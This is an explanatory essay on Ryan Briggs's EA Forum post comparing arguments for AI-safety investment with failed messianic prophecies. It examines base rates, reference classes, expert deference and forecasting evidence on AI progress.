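# "The AI Messiah": Ryan Briggs's comparison of AI-risk arguments with messianic prophecy

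## What the post says and where it appeared

Ryan C. Briggs, a political scientist, published *The AI Messiah* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, on 5 May 2022. In a few paragraphs, he argued that the usual case for spending heavily on AI safety has the same form as a religious prophecy, and that prophecies of this form have so far always failed. The post drew 44 comments.

The comparison starts with an imagined meeting in which a man tells you that God is coming to earth. He can't say when. It may be in 100 or 200 years, or later, but it may also be in 20. He says that if people are not ready, everyone will die, or there could be hell on earth. If they have prepared well enough, there will be heaven on earth, and their descendants might spread across the galaxy and keep civilization going until the end of time.

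Briggs leaves his readers to match the man's lines with their counterparts in the AI debate. Most people on the forum could do that at once. For anyone else, the matching goes roughly like this:

| The man | The case for large investments in AI safety |
| --- | --- |
| God is coming to earth. | People will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, and systems far beyond human ability may follow. |
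| Perhaps in 200 years, perhaps in 20. | Nobody knows the date, but an early one is likely enough to plan for. |
| We need to be ready. | Researchers must first work out alignment: how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. |
| If we are not, we die, or worse. | A powerful AI with the wrong aims could kill everyone or cause suffering on a vast scale. |
| If we are, we get heaven on earth. | A powerful AI with the right aims could end disease and poverty. |
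| Our descendants might fill the galaxy. | The people who could live in the future vastly outnumber those alive now, so even a small change in the odds of survival matters enormously. |

The dates make the matter urgent ("perhaps in 20") without letting an uneventful decade count against the man ("perhaps in 200"). The line about the galaxy makes the prize so large that even a slim chance he is right looks like reason enough to spend money.

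### The author, the movement and the contest

Ryan Briggs is an associate professor in the University of Guelph's political science department and its institute of development studies, according to the university's page *Ryan Briggs*. He works on the political economy of poverty alleviation, including where foreign aid projects end up within recipient countries. On the forum he writes as ryancbriggs, and his comments there draw on that research. He wrote the post as a member of the effective altruism community, which he calls "us" throughout.

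Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. Some of its members work on global health and poverty (close to Briggs's own field), some on animal welfare, and some on risks from AI. By 2022 AI risk was one of the movement's main causes, and a commenter under the post treated it as a growing one. It has since become more central. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, a later memo on the movement's direction, describes how the AI safety movement is growing while some people now see EA as a legacy movement that will fade away.

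In 2022 the movement was also offering money for criticism of itself. On 25 March, Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) gave notice of a prize contest in *Pre-announcing a contest for critiques and red teaming*, and on 1 June they opened it with *Announcing a contest* (2022). To red-team an idea is to look for the strongest reasonable case against it, whatever you think of it yourself. They set aside $100,000 from a programme of the FTX Future Fund and set a deadline of 1 September. Judges would consider how far an entry had changed their minds about something important. The organisers received 341 submissions and awarded $120,000 to 31 of them.

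It is unclear whether "The AI Messiah" was among the 341 submissions. It was eligible, because Vaintrob and colleagues accepted work posted from 25 March onwards. It is not among the tagged entries on the EA Forum's *Criticism and Red Teaming Contest* page, though several posts from before the June announcement are. It could still have been entered, because authors could also use a form, as they did for 105 of the submissions, and anyone could refer another person's work. The post won no prize.

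The post would probably have done poorly on some of the criteria. Vaintrob and colleagues hoped for pieces that engaged with existing replies and recommended a specific action or change of belief, but Briggs cites no earlier replies and recommends nothing. Vaintrob and colleagues also said they were just as interested in places where EA was not weird enough as in worries that it was too weird.

One of the top prizes, $20,000, went to Jennifer Lin, who challenged the central assumptions of Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, a standard forecast of when transformative AI might arrive. One of those assumptions was that the AI architectures of 2022 might scale up to AGI. Her criticism was very different from Briggs's post, which doesn't depend on how AI systems work.

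### Terms

Briggs uses "messianic claim" to mean a claim that a god-like being may come soon, bringing heaven on earth if we prepare and ruin if we do not. He gave this definition in reply to a commenter who had asked which past claims he meant. He wanted a class narrower than all predictions of transformative change but broader than predictions about one kind of technology. A messiah is ordinarily a promised saviour, but the being in Briggs's definition may also destroy everyone.

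"Messianic" is easily confused with "millenarian" and "apocalyptic". Millenarian believers expect a sudden and total transformation of the world, usually within their own era, but don't necessarily await a particular being. The word comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation. Apocalyptic believers expect the present world to end in catastrophe, whether or not anything good follows. The man in the story is messianic in Briggs's sense, and his message also has millenarian and apocalyptic elements. The label matters because it affects which past predictions one counts.

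A base rate is how often claims of a given kind have turned out true, or events of a given kind have happened, in the past. The reference class is the set of past cases chosen as similar enough to supply that rate. To estimate whether a new restaurant will last five years, you could look up how many new restaurants do. This is taking the outside view, which means judging a case by the record of similar cases. You could also taste the food and read the lease, which is taking the inside view, or judging the case by its own details. Taking the outside view is quick and makes you harder to fool, but the answer depends on whether you count all restaurants, restaurants on that street, or restaurants with that owner.

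Lin's review is inside-view criticism. Briggs's argument takes the outside view throughout.

### The argument

Put as numbered steps, it runs:

1. Most arguments for large investments in alignment research have the form of a messianic claim.
2. People have made many such claims in the past, and every one of them has turned out false.
3. Surveys of experts or elites, within the community that makes the claim or in adjacent ones, should not move us much. Relying on them is circular, and in past cases deferring to such people would have led us astray.
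4. So arguments of this form deserve "very close to zero weight".

Briggs put most of his effort into step 1. He asked readers to tell him if it was wrong, and he granted that the story of the man might seem glib. The step covers only arguments for large investments, and only most of those. Someone who wants a modest research budget because today's systems already misbehave is not making a messianic claim.

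The two cases share a "form" in the sense of an outline: a being of enormous power, an uncertain date, two opposite outcomes, and a duty to prepare. Briggs can't mean logical form, where two arguments of the same form are valid or invalid together, because the man in the story hardly argues; he makes an announcement and draws advice from it. A shared outline does not by itself make two claims equally likely to be true. The bad record of the old claims counts against the new one only if the outline is connected with whatever made the old ones fail. If they failed because there was no god to arrive, that reason does not obviously apply to a machine that people are trying to build. Briggs does not argue for the connection, and commenters quickly disputed his reference class.

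He also doesn't list or count the failed claims. In a comment under the post he softened step 2 slightly, supposing that he and the commenter could agree that claims of this type are "rarely correct". The difference between "never" and "rarely" matters because if one such claim in a hundred came true, and ignoring it killed everyone, preparing would obviously make sense. The argument therefore works only if such claims have very nearly always failed, or if there is a reason to think the AI claim is less likely to be true than the average claim of its type.

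Step 3 concerns deference to experts. A reader who can't judge the technical case would naturally turn to people who can, and might let their opinion outweigh a poor base rate. Briggs replies that people in a community of believers are there partly because they believe, so a survey of them mostly measures who joined. The strength of this reply depends on what he means by "adjacent" communities, which he doesn't say. The step is modest if he means EA's close allies. But if he means machine-learning researchers in general, he is setting aside most of the people who know how the technology works, and he would need to show that they too entered the field because of the prophecy.

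Step 4 is about the weight of an argument, not the probability of an event. Giving an argument no weight leaves your opinion unchanged rather than reducing the probability to zero. So a reader could accept all four steps and still think AI dangerous on other grounds, and Briggs later warned against sliding from his scepticism into complacency. He also introduces this part of the post with the word "personally", and he accepts that other people choose different reference classes or have inside-view arguments that they find compelling. As he states it, the conclusion is aimed at someone who shares his choice of reference class and has no detailed view of the technology to set against it.

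### What Briggs was and was not trying to do

Separately from the four steps, the post also comments on EA as a community. Briggs observes that many effective altruists pledge themselves to the cause, tithe and keep special diets, and that they hold mass gatherings and meet in small groups to discuss texts by the movement's elites. He adds that religious communities fairly often produce messianic ideas, so perhaps it is unsurprising that part of this one wants to prepare for a messiah. This comes close to a genealogical critique, which draws a conclusion about a belief from its origin, but Briggs only suggests where the belief came from. His base-rate argument does not depend on EA having these features.

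Briggs opens the post by saying he hopes nobody will read his directness as mockery of, or disdain for, people who care about AI risk or religious people. He says he wants to make room for discussion of the overlap between religion and EA, and that he is not disputing the content of the arguments about AI. In the comments he added that he had not been trying to dissuade anyone from believing that AGI might be a large risk to humanity. He found the messianic character of the claim interesting, and thought that people who worry about AGI might benefit from knowing how they sound to some listeners. He also did not intend the comparison with religion as a criticism. He called religions "kind of amazing" because they have reproduced themselves and shaped behaviour for thousands of years, and he thought EA could learn from them.

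These aims are slightly at odds with the paragraph on base rates. Besides pointing out a likeness, Briggs said how little weight he gives such arguments and why, and anyone could accept his reason, whatever they already think about AI. He told one commenter that it is "quite remarkable" to believe that the god-like figure failed to appear every other time but that this time we are right. His disclaimers are a fair guide to what he wanted from the post, and there is no reason to treat him as a campaigner against AI safety. Still, a reader who accepts the likeness, the record of failure and the distrust of insiders has a reason to worry less, whether or not Briggs meant to give one.

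## Whether failed prophecies count against AI-risk claims

In January 2010, a LessWrong user called taw made much the same argument as Briggs later did, counting failed prophecies against predictions about AI. LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning, and many of its members expected a "singularity", the point at which machines overtake human intelligence and transform the world. Taw classed this expectation among "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", a huge class that taw said had a "consistent 0% success rate". Taw said that beliefs in almost omnipotent beings and promises of eternal life had the same record, and counted the latter against cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Taw invited readers to find a convincing class that made any of these things probable, and predicted that they would fail.

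Six weeks earlier, taw (2009) had gone further in *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, and further than Briggs ever did, by telling a commenter that even a fairly bad reference class is far more reliable than the best inside view anyone can realistically expect.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and is among the best-known writers on AI risk, responded by putting taw's scepticism in the class of "beliefs the future will be just like the past". He said that class also had a success rate of zero. He called this kind of argument "reference class tennis", in which each side picks whichever class gives the answer it wants.

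Yudkowsky's reference class was not quite fair. As another reader pointed out, the future could differ from the past in many ways without superhuman AI, and taw had not denied this. But taw's reference class was also loose. Several readers said that a new world had in fact arrived, first with farming and again with the Industrial Revolution. Those changes count as successes in a tally of events, but in a tally of predictions they count only if someone foresaw them. Briggs's premise is about claims, so the tally of predictions is the relevant one for his argument.

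### How alike the cases have to be

Reference classes work well for some forecasts. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman helped popularize the method, and Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) describes it as a technique that unusually good forecasters use. Yudkowsky accepted all this but objected to how broadly taw had applied the method.

The experiments he had in mind concern small, repeated tasks. In one, researchers asked a group of people exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping, and on average these people expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group, asked only for a finishing date, expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another experiment, Japanese students expected to hand in their essays ten days early but handed them in one day early, as they said they had done in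 the past. A forecast based on their last few essays would have been more accurate than one based on their plans.

Yudkowsky compared predicting from past cases to drawing balls from a barrel. After enough draws you know a lot about the next ball, because they all come from the same barrel. Years later he turned the idea into a rule that if the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from each other, you are making an analogy, and you can't cite the experiments on predicting from past cases to support it.

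By that rule, Briggs's comparison is an analogy. Failed messianic claims mostly resemble one another in their source (a revelation, a scripture or a leader with a calling) and in lacking a mechanism that an outsider could examine. The AI claim is similar in outline, but it has a different source and includes a mechanism, which may be right or wrong.

The rule may be too strict, though. One reader objected that even "my shopping this year is like my shopping in past years" is a judgement, only a much easier one, and that reference classes and analogies differ only in degree. That seems right, but Briggs's comparison is still much closer to an analogy than to a reference class.

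A LessWrong reader offered a better test by asking why reference classes work at all. The reader answered that grouping things by visible features also tends to group them by the hidden features that determine what happens. For example, a student's essays may all be affected by the same habit of procrastinating. For Briggs's comparison, the hidden feature could be a human weakness for stories in which everything is about to end and our own efforts decide how. That explanation is plausible, and the weakness might well affect AI forecasts too. The hidden feature can't be the absence of a god, because AI-risk claims don't depend on one.

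One of Yudkowsky's opponents also listed longer-range cases in which a forecaster would have done well by ignoring the details and looking at earlier decades: scares about running out of coal, food or oil, political parties that seemed to have won power for good, and recessions that looked like the end of capitalism. Yudkowsky replied with nuclear weapons, powered flight, the moon landing and the internet, where "that's never happened" was a poor guide. His opponent answered that none of those had changed the economy's long-run growth rate of around 3% a year.

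Both men chose their examples after the fact. Robin Hanson, an economist who trusts the outside view more than Yudkowsky does, proposed under taw's 2009 post that someone collect past disputes, code the features of each, and check which rules of thumb would have correctly predicted the winners. Such a study would provide real evidence, but neither taw nor Briggs had anything like it. "0%" and "all of them have been wrong" are impressions of the record, though probably not bad ones.

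Hanson also took the outside view, but he got a very different answer from taw's. He used past jumps in the speed of economic growth as his reference class, and calculated that after the next jump the economy would double every week or two. Taking the outside view of the same question can therefore lead one person to predict that nothing will happen and another to predict the largest change in history.

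### Jackson's three warnings

In the first question under Briggs's post, a commenter named Jackson asked whether he meant the class of religious claims about an impending apocalypse or the class of all claims about transformative change in the near future. Jackson agreed that the religious claims had a bad record but thought that class was too narrow to include worries with a technical basis. He said the wider class included some important correct predictions and gave three examples.

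In 1942 a physicist tells you that atomic weapons are coming, in 10 years or perhaps 100, and that humanity might go extinct if nobody prepares. In January 2020 a doctor tells you that a new disease could kill millions unless the authorities lock down the province today. In 1519 a scout tells the Aztec court that strangers have landed in giant boats, and some priests wonder whether a god has returned. The court knows how bad the priests' forecasts are and ignores the whole thing, and soon afterwards the strangers destroy the empire. (Many historians think the story about the returning god grew up after the conquest. Jackson's point survives without it.)

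These examples count against the idea that dramatic warnings are always false, but they are less useful for estimating a base rate, because Jackson picked them for having come true. An estimate would also have to include doctors who warned of epidemics that never became widespread, such as the American swine flu scare of 1976, and scientists who predicted mass famine by the 1980s. Two of the three warnings were also about threats that had already arrived, the virus in Wuhan and the ships on the coast. Only the physicist was forecasting something that did not yet exist. The weapon he predicted existed within three years, but the extinction he feared has not happened.

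Briggs replied with his definition of a messianic claim, which he called the natural starting point for thinking about AGI. The definition excludes the bomb and the virus, since neither is a god-like being, but the Spanish are harder to exclude. Another commenter thought they fit the definition surprisingly well from the point of view of a people facing overwhelming weapons, but only the half that predicts ruin. History has many cases of strangers arriving and ruin following, but the closest example the commenter could find of heaven following was the Perry Expedition, the American naval mission that forced Japan to open to trade in the 1850s.

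Jackson replied that he meant AI is no more like Christianity than it is like a new technology, a plague or an invasion, not that stories about arriving gods come true. He thought the conquests were apt because small groups with better technology had overwhelmed large societies. He also offered a case in which people could act on what they learned about the newcomers. In the Musket Wars of 1807 to 1837, Māori groups fought as many as 3,000 battles and raids after some of them obtained European guns. The groups that armed first, like the Ngāpuhi under Hongi Hika, gained land and captives from the rest, but the Māori as a whole lost terribly. Jackson admitted that this was not an inspiring precedent.

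The missing heaven matters a lot for Briggs's definition, because a claim needs both halves to be messianic. It matters much less when deciding whether to spend money on alignment, since someone who thinks AI might kill everyone has a reason to prepare even if the best available outcome is that life goes on as before. A zero success rate for "a powerful being arrives and we get either paradise or ruin" is compatible with a fair success rate for "something powerful arrives and we get ruin", because the second claim predicts less.

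### The same speech about the climate

Two commenters applied the argument to climate change. Richard imagined a sceptic who says that climate scientists keep predicting disaster, but that humanity has heard many such predictions and all have been wrong. The other commenter rewrote the man's speech for an environmentalist, who warns that human greed will bring disaster, maybe in 100 or 200 years but maybe in 20, and that we can avert it and live in harmony if we change our ways. The second commenter granted that some environmentalists are ideological, such as those who give the world 12 years or who oppose nuclear power, but thought this a weak reason to doubt climate science.

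The parallel shows that a shared outline can't settle the matter. Briggs can answer that the climate speech contains no god-like being and so falls outside his class, but then he has to hold that such claims fail because of the being, and not because of the uncertain date, the two opposite outcomes or the call to prepare. He could also answer that we believe climate scientists because of their measurements, and that without the measurements we would be right to ignore the warning. I think that answer is better, and it makes the base rate a starting point that evidence can outweigh.

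### Where an AI differs from a messiah

If the comparison depends on the kind of creature being predicted, it matters how closely an AI resembles a messiah. Jackson pointed out that in the classic story believers know what the messiah wants, whereas the worry about AI is that its aims may be unknown or bizarre. He thought this was closer to stories about sorcerers who summon demons. The difference weakens the claim that the two arguments have the same form, but it does little to defend AI forecasts, because stories about summoned demons have come true no more often than messianic ones.

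A bigger difference is that people build an AI, whereas believers can only prepare for a messiah to arrive. Another commenter, drawing on Thomas Moynihan's book *X-Risk*, made a related distinction between a religious apocalypse, which God controls, and a secular one, in which only humanity can prevent the loss of everything of value. The commenter wasn't sure how well people keep to this distinction in practice. The difference directly affects the base rate because the relevant record for something people try to build is that of engineering projects. Unlike the record for gods, it includes many successes (aircraft, moon rockets) as well as many failures (perpetual motion, the alchemists' elixir).

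Recent arguments about AI mostly choose among worldly classes like these. Thompson (2026) reports in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor group AI with electricity, the car and the internet. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* takes the opposite view, that AI will start improving itself within 2 to 10 years and that calculations based on ordinary technologies will then be irrelevant. Even the ordinary class may not be comforting. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* compares AI with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, whose immense harms sometimes lasted for generations.

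Jackson's remaining doubt was about how many separate messianic claims there have been. He counted Christianity as the big one and Judaism as another, wasn't sure about Islam, and thought most religions not very messianic at all. That is an undercount. Many Muslims await the Mahdi, and Buddhists have a future Buddha, Maitreya. But he was right about the problem. A hundred preachers who each announce that Christ will return in their own lifetime are not a hundred independent tests. They read the same book, and if the book is wrong they all fail together. (Briggs himself later suggested that people from cultures steeped in such stories may reach for them when they describe AI.)

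### What counts as a failure

William Miller, an American preacher, told his followers to expect Christ by 1844, and his movement settled on 22 October. That prophecy failed. But the man in Briggs's story gives no firm date, so his claim can remain unresolved but never be proved wrong. Many of the religious claims in Briggs's class also lack a firm date. It would be more accurate to say that all the dated claims have failed and the undated ones have not yet come true.

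This defense is weaker than it seems. If a believer says the end will probably come within a lifetime, and twenty lifetimes pass without it, each one should have lowered our confidence a little. The same applies to AI forecasts. Critics can eventually mark a forecast like the AI Futures Project's 2 to 10 years right or wrong, so such forecasts can build up a record of their own.

If a prediction of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would be here to record it, so we would see only failed predictions whether or not extinction was a serious danger. Commenters raised this objection against taw in both discussions. taw replied that it applies only to disasters that either kill everyone or don't happen. Most disasters vary in size. taw expected that if nuclear war had a real chance of wiping out humanity, we would also see smaller nuclear wars, with millions dead, every couple of years.

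"Every couple of years" is surely too strong, but the reply is sound for any danger that would usually strike at less than full force. It doesn't rule out a danger that might come all at once, which is how some people picture an AI takeover. The protection also applies only to prophecies of ruin. If heaven on earth had ever arrived, many people would have witnessed it, so the lack of any memory of one is ordinary evidence that such promises fail.

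### A worked example

A rule from the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much the choice of class matters. Suppose that each case has the same unknown chance of success, and that before looking at any cases you consider every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. You then see n cases, of which s succeed. Your probability that the next one succeeds should be

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

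Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the observed cases. With no data it gives a probability of 1/2, and the imaginary cases matter less as real ones accumulate.

The counts below are invented to illustrate the rule. Nobody in these debates made a real count.

| What you count | Successes | Cases | Probability for the next claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
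| Messianic prophecies, one by one | 0 | 200 | 1/202, about 0.5% |
| The same prophecies, grouped into five traditions | 0 | 5 | 1/7, about 14% |
| A wider class of warnings about transformative change | 3 | 20 | 4/22, about 18% |

The answer changes by a factor of nearly 37 between the top row and the bottom row, even though nothing about AI has changed. The middle row addresses Jackson's worry that the prophecies may not be independent. If 200 prophecies are really five claims that people have repeated, they are far weaker evidence against a sixth claim.

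The rule assumes that every prediction has the same chance of coming true and that, if you knew that chance, one result would tell you nothing more about the next. Yudkowsky's barrel example was about this assumption. The rule can't be used to test the assumption, so you have to judge first whether it holds by considering what prophecies and AI forecasts have in common, which already means taking something like an inside view.

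The 0.5% estimate also depends too much on the rule's starting assumption to support an argument for or against spending on alignment research. Half a percent of eight billion people is 40 million, which would seem a strong reason to fund that research even on Briggs's choice of class. But the data contain no real successes, so the numerator in 1/202 is entirely the imaginary success that the rule started with. Starting with half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure, as some statisticians prefer, lowers the estimate to about 0.25%.

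Probably no one can identify the right reference class for a single event such as the arrival of AGI. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue that statistical tools can reduce the difficulty when making many predictions at once, but that these tools alone can't solve it when estimating one individual probability.

In *Multitudinous outside views*, a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) faces the same problem in estimating Kim Jong Un's life expectancy. You might look at North Korean men of his age, his father and grandfather, or dictators. If you narrow the class to dictators of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Qaddafi after he gave up his weapons programme, Kim is the only member. Each class comes from a prior idea of what keeps dictators alive. The superforecaster advises consulting several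 classes and models, and gives AI as one of the examples. Following that advice, you would give Briggs's class some weight alongside the new technologies, the invasions and the jumps in economic growth.

### "Outside view" and what is left of the argument

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued in 2021 that people should stop saying "outside view". The phrase originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but he roughly estimated that only about a fifth of the uses he met involved one. People also used it when they extended a trend, deferred to experts, corrected for a bias they suspected in their own community, or merely felt that something sounded too weird, like "doomsday cult material". He listed things people call outside views and things they call inside views, and one well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both lists. He complained that the good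 experimental record of reference classes gave the other methods undeserved credibility. He didn't object to using those methods, but wanted people to name the one they were using.

Yudkowsky worried that people would relabel everything "reference class forecasting". Another commenter thought it would be enough to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", and doubted that most intellectuals take such views seriously enough.

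Briggs called his argument "simple base rate reasoning". On Kokotajlo's list, though, it looks more like an analogy, which Kokotajlo describes as a reference class with lower standards, combined with a correction for believers' bias. Both are legitimate to use, but they don't justify an estimate "very close to zero".

Failed prophecies do give a listener who knows nothing about AI except the outline of the story a reason to start with a low probability that it is true. People have told that story many times without any basis, and they seem to enjoy it whether or not it is true. The record counts most against the promise of heaven, for which nobody in the thread found a clear precedent. It counts much less against the warning of catastrophe, because powerful new things have arrived before and ruined people who weren't ready for them.

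## Whether believers' judgement and new evidence should move an outsider

A low starting probability matters little if good evidence can raise it. A persuasive case and the agreement of informed people usually raise a probability, but Briggs thought they should count for almost nothing here.

### Learned helplessness

A commenter named Thomas, who was planning a career in AI safety, began his reply by conceding a good deal to Briggs. He said that most people who meet a complicated argument like the one for AI risk are in a state of "epistemic learned helplessness". They have heard many similar arguments that were convincing but wrong, or convincing arguments on both sides, so they no longer treat how convincing an argument sounds as much evidence that it is true. The blogger Scott Alexander, who popularized the phrase, described reading crank histories of the ancient world and finding each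 one persuasive until he read the rebuttal. Thomas thought this habit was often wise, because people fall for false arguments all the time.

He said the habit, carried too far, becomes "modest epistemology", in which you distrust your own reasoning merely because people with superficially similar beliefs disagree with you. A consistently modest person would put the chance of being asleep right now at one in three, and would give Christianity a 31.1% chance of being the correct religion, Islam 24.9% and Hinduism 15.2%.

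Those examples make modesty look less reasonable than it is. The mathematician Robert Aumann showed that two rational people can't disagree if they start from the same probabilities and their current estimates are common knowledge between them. So if you and an equally careful person still disagree after comparing numbers, one of Aumann's conditions has failed, and the fault may be yours. But real people rarely start from the same probabilities, which is one reason *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* gives for doubting that the result applies to practical disagreements.

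Thomas admitted that EA, like religious fundamentalism, takes weird ideas seriously. He still felt entitled to act on the AI argument because he thought the community reasoned better than average. He cited its calibration (matching your confidence to how often you are right), its clever people, its long and careful thought, and its encouragement of scepticism. He expected that if he worked on a question for long enough, posted his answer on the forum and invited attacks, he would eventually get it right, or at least see that it was too hard. He compared following strange ideas to riding a train to "crazy town". Each stop more than doubles the good you can do but brings stranger ideas, and at some point the ideas are no longer correct, so riders need good judgement to know where to get off. He was very worried that the community would lose that judgement, and put the chance at "probably over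 10%".

But most movements believe this about themselves. William Miller reached his date for the Second Coming after years of close study, and his followers printed newspapers that answered their critics. Thomas foresaw this objection and said that asking "but what about from the outside?" was just modest epistemology again. He has a point, since if the objection always held, nobody could conclude that they had reasoned well. But outsiders can't share his view from the inside, and his confidence in it gives them little evidence. They need something they can check, such as a record of forecasts.

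Briggs said that Thomas had understood him well and had expressed some of his ideas better than he had. When another commenter asked where they differed, Briggs said that a very large part of the difference was how much to trust inside and outside views. He also placed himself nearer the humble end of a spectrum. "Very close to zero weight" is therefore at one end of a scale that also includes Thomas's position, and how humble to be depends partly on the available evidence.

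### When other people's opinions are the evidence

An anonymous commenter drew on experience to support Briggs's distrust of expert surveys. When the commenter asked EAs interested in AI risk why they thought it so important, one of their first answers was often that many smart people were very worried. The commenter thought this was understandable, but unhealthy if many people did it. When many people defer to the same few, their agreement adds no evidence beyond what those few know.

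Another commenter answered that people's reasons for a belief matter only if you are using their belief as your evidence. If you take a medicine because your doctor recommends it, you should care how well your doctor reasons. But suppose you walk outside into sunshine and a cool breeze, and a man who is always cheerful tells you the weather is lovely. He would probably say the same in drizzle, but you can see the sky yourself, so his unreliability shouldn't make you doubt that the weather is good.

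This limits step 3 to people who are deferring. It is less help to an outsider who can't easily look at the sky. In 2022, examining the evidence for AI risk directly mostly meant following a long argument about machines that nobody had built, which is just the kind of argument that someone practising learned helplessness would distrust.

An experiment in April and May 2023 comes close to testing what happens when outsiders do follow the argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how researchers brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The researchers found the worried participants, all experts, through the wider EA community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that also paid for the study. Over eight weeks the participants read, argued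 online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

Hardly anyone changed their mind. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worriers' fell from 25% to 20%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Stubbornness is common in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in one clearly reported that anyone's beliefs had shifted.

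The result gives Briggs some support. People with good forecasting records, mostly from outside the community, heard the case for AI risk at length and still put the risk near zero. One reader of the study called this an extremely strong signal that the argument wasn't good enough to overcome the fact that long, complicated arguments about the future usually fail. But the researchers also found that, for both groups, learning whether their own peers had changed their minds would be among the most informative evidence. So if relying on peers is a reason to discount the worriers' opinion, it also applies to the sceptics.

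The groups also agreed more than you would expect from their headline numbers. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worrier 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed mostly about what would follow, and when. The worriers' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

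### How much evidence it takes

Bayes' rule gives the effect of evidence on a starting probability. In terms of odds, it is

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false).

The invented counts of past claims give starting probabilities of 0.5% and 18%, which are odds of 1 to 201 and 4 to 18. Evidence that is 20 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false raises the first odds to 20 to 201, or about 9%, and the second to 80 to 18, or about 82%.

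| Starting probability | Factor of 1 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 20 | Factor of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 9% | 50% |
| 18% | 18% | 40% | 82% | 98% |

The factor of 20 is only an illustration, as are the others. Nobody has measured the true one.

Giving an argument zero weight means multiplying the odds by a factor of 1. Learned helplessness can justify a factor near 1 for a persuasive essay, because clever people would probably write persuasive essays about AI doom whether or not it was coming. It doesn't justify the same factor for a test result. The failed prophecies don't justify it either, because they already went into the starting odds, and Briggs would be counting them twice if he also used them to dismiss the evidence.

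A single percentage can also hide how little anyone knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. For AI risk, CSET would rather report both a lower and an upper bound than one average. The figures in the table differ widely for a similar reason, and more calculation won't narrow the gap.

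### Part one: very powerful AI is coming

The man in Briggs's story claims that something very powerful is coming, that it will bring catastrophe if we are unprepared, and that it will bring great good if we are prepared. The evidence since 2022 is much more relevant to some of these claims than to others.

The commenter with the shortest answer to Briggs wrote that the difference between the man's god and AI is that "gods are imaginary, and AI is real." The commenter asked what you should think if the man could show that praying to his god worked. If anyone who learned the rituals got real benefits, people had made billions from "industrialized prayer", and the prayers kept getting easier and more effective, you would have to take the god's coming seriously.

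Later evidence supports that reply. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* puts the combined annualized revenue of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at $30.4 billion by the end of 2025, up from about $6.4 billion a year earlier. This growth is evidence that AI works, but it doesn't show what more advanced AI will do when it arrives.

Forecasts made in the year of Briggs's post are better evidence of who expected this. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast the answers to 172 questions about threats to humanity. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the 38 questions that could be scored by 2025. Four of these were about AI performance on three standard tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and about AI winning a gold medal at the International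 Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. For the gold medal, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

We can use these numbers to do a rough version of the Bayesian calculation with real data. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome about two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives a factor of about 65 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. That is far too high, because multiplying treats the results as independent, when faster-than-expected improvement in language models explains most of them, much as one mistaken scripture can explain a hundred failed prophecies. We can say only that the factor lies somewhere between 2 and 65. It also compares two groups' views of the next few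 years, a much narrower question than whether a god-like machine is coming.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change. So taw's habit of expecting the future to look like the past worked well for most subjects, but AI was a clear exception.

Epoch AI's figures come from a survey that also tests Thomas's claim about his community's judgement. In it, 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction, so they were much like the people Briggs had in mind. Their median forecasts were close on most measures of technical skill. For example, they expected a top score of 40% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the actual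 top score was 40.7%. They were worse at forecasting effects in the wider world. They expected revenue of $16 billion, about half the true figure, and thought 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did.

By July 2026, AI models were making such forecasts themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its forecasting test.

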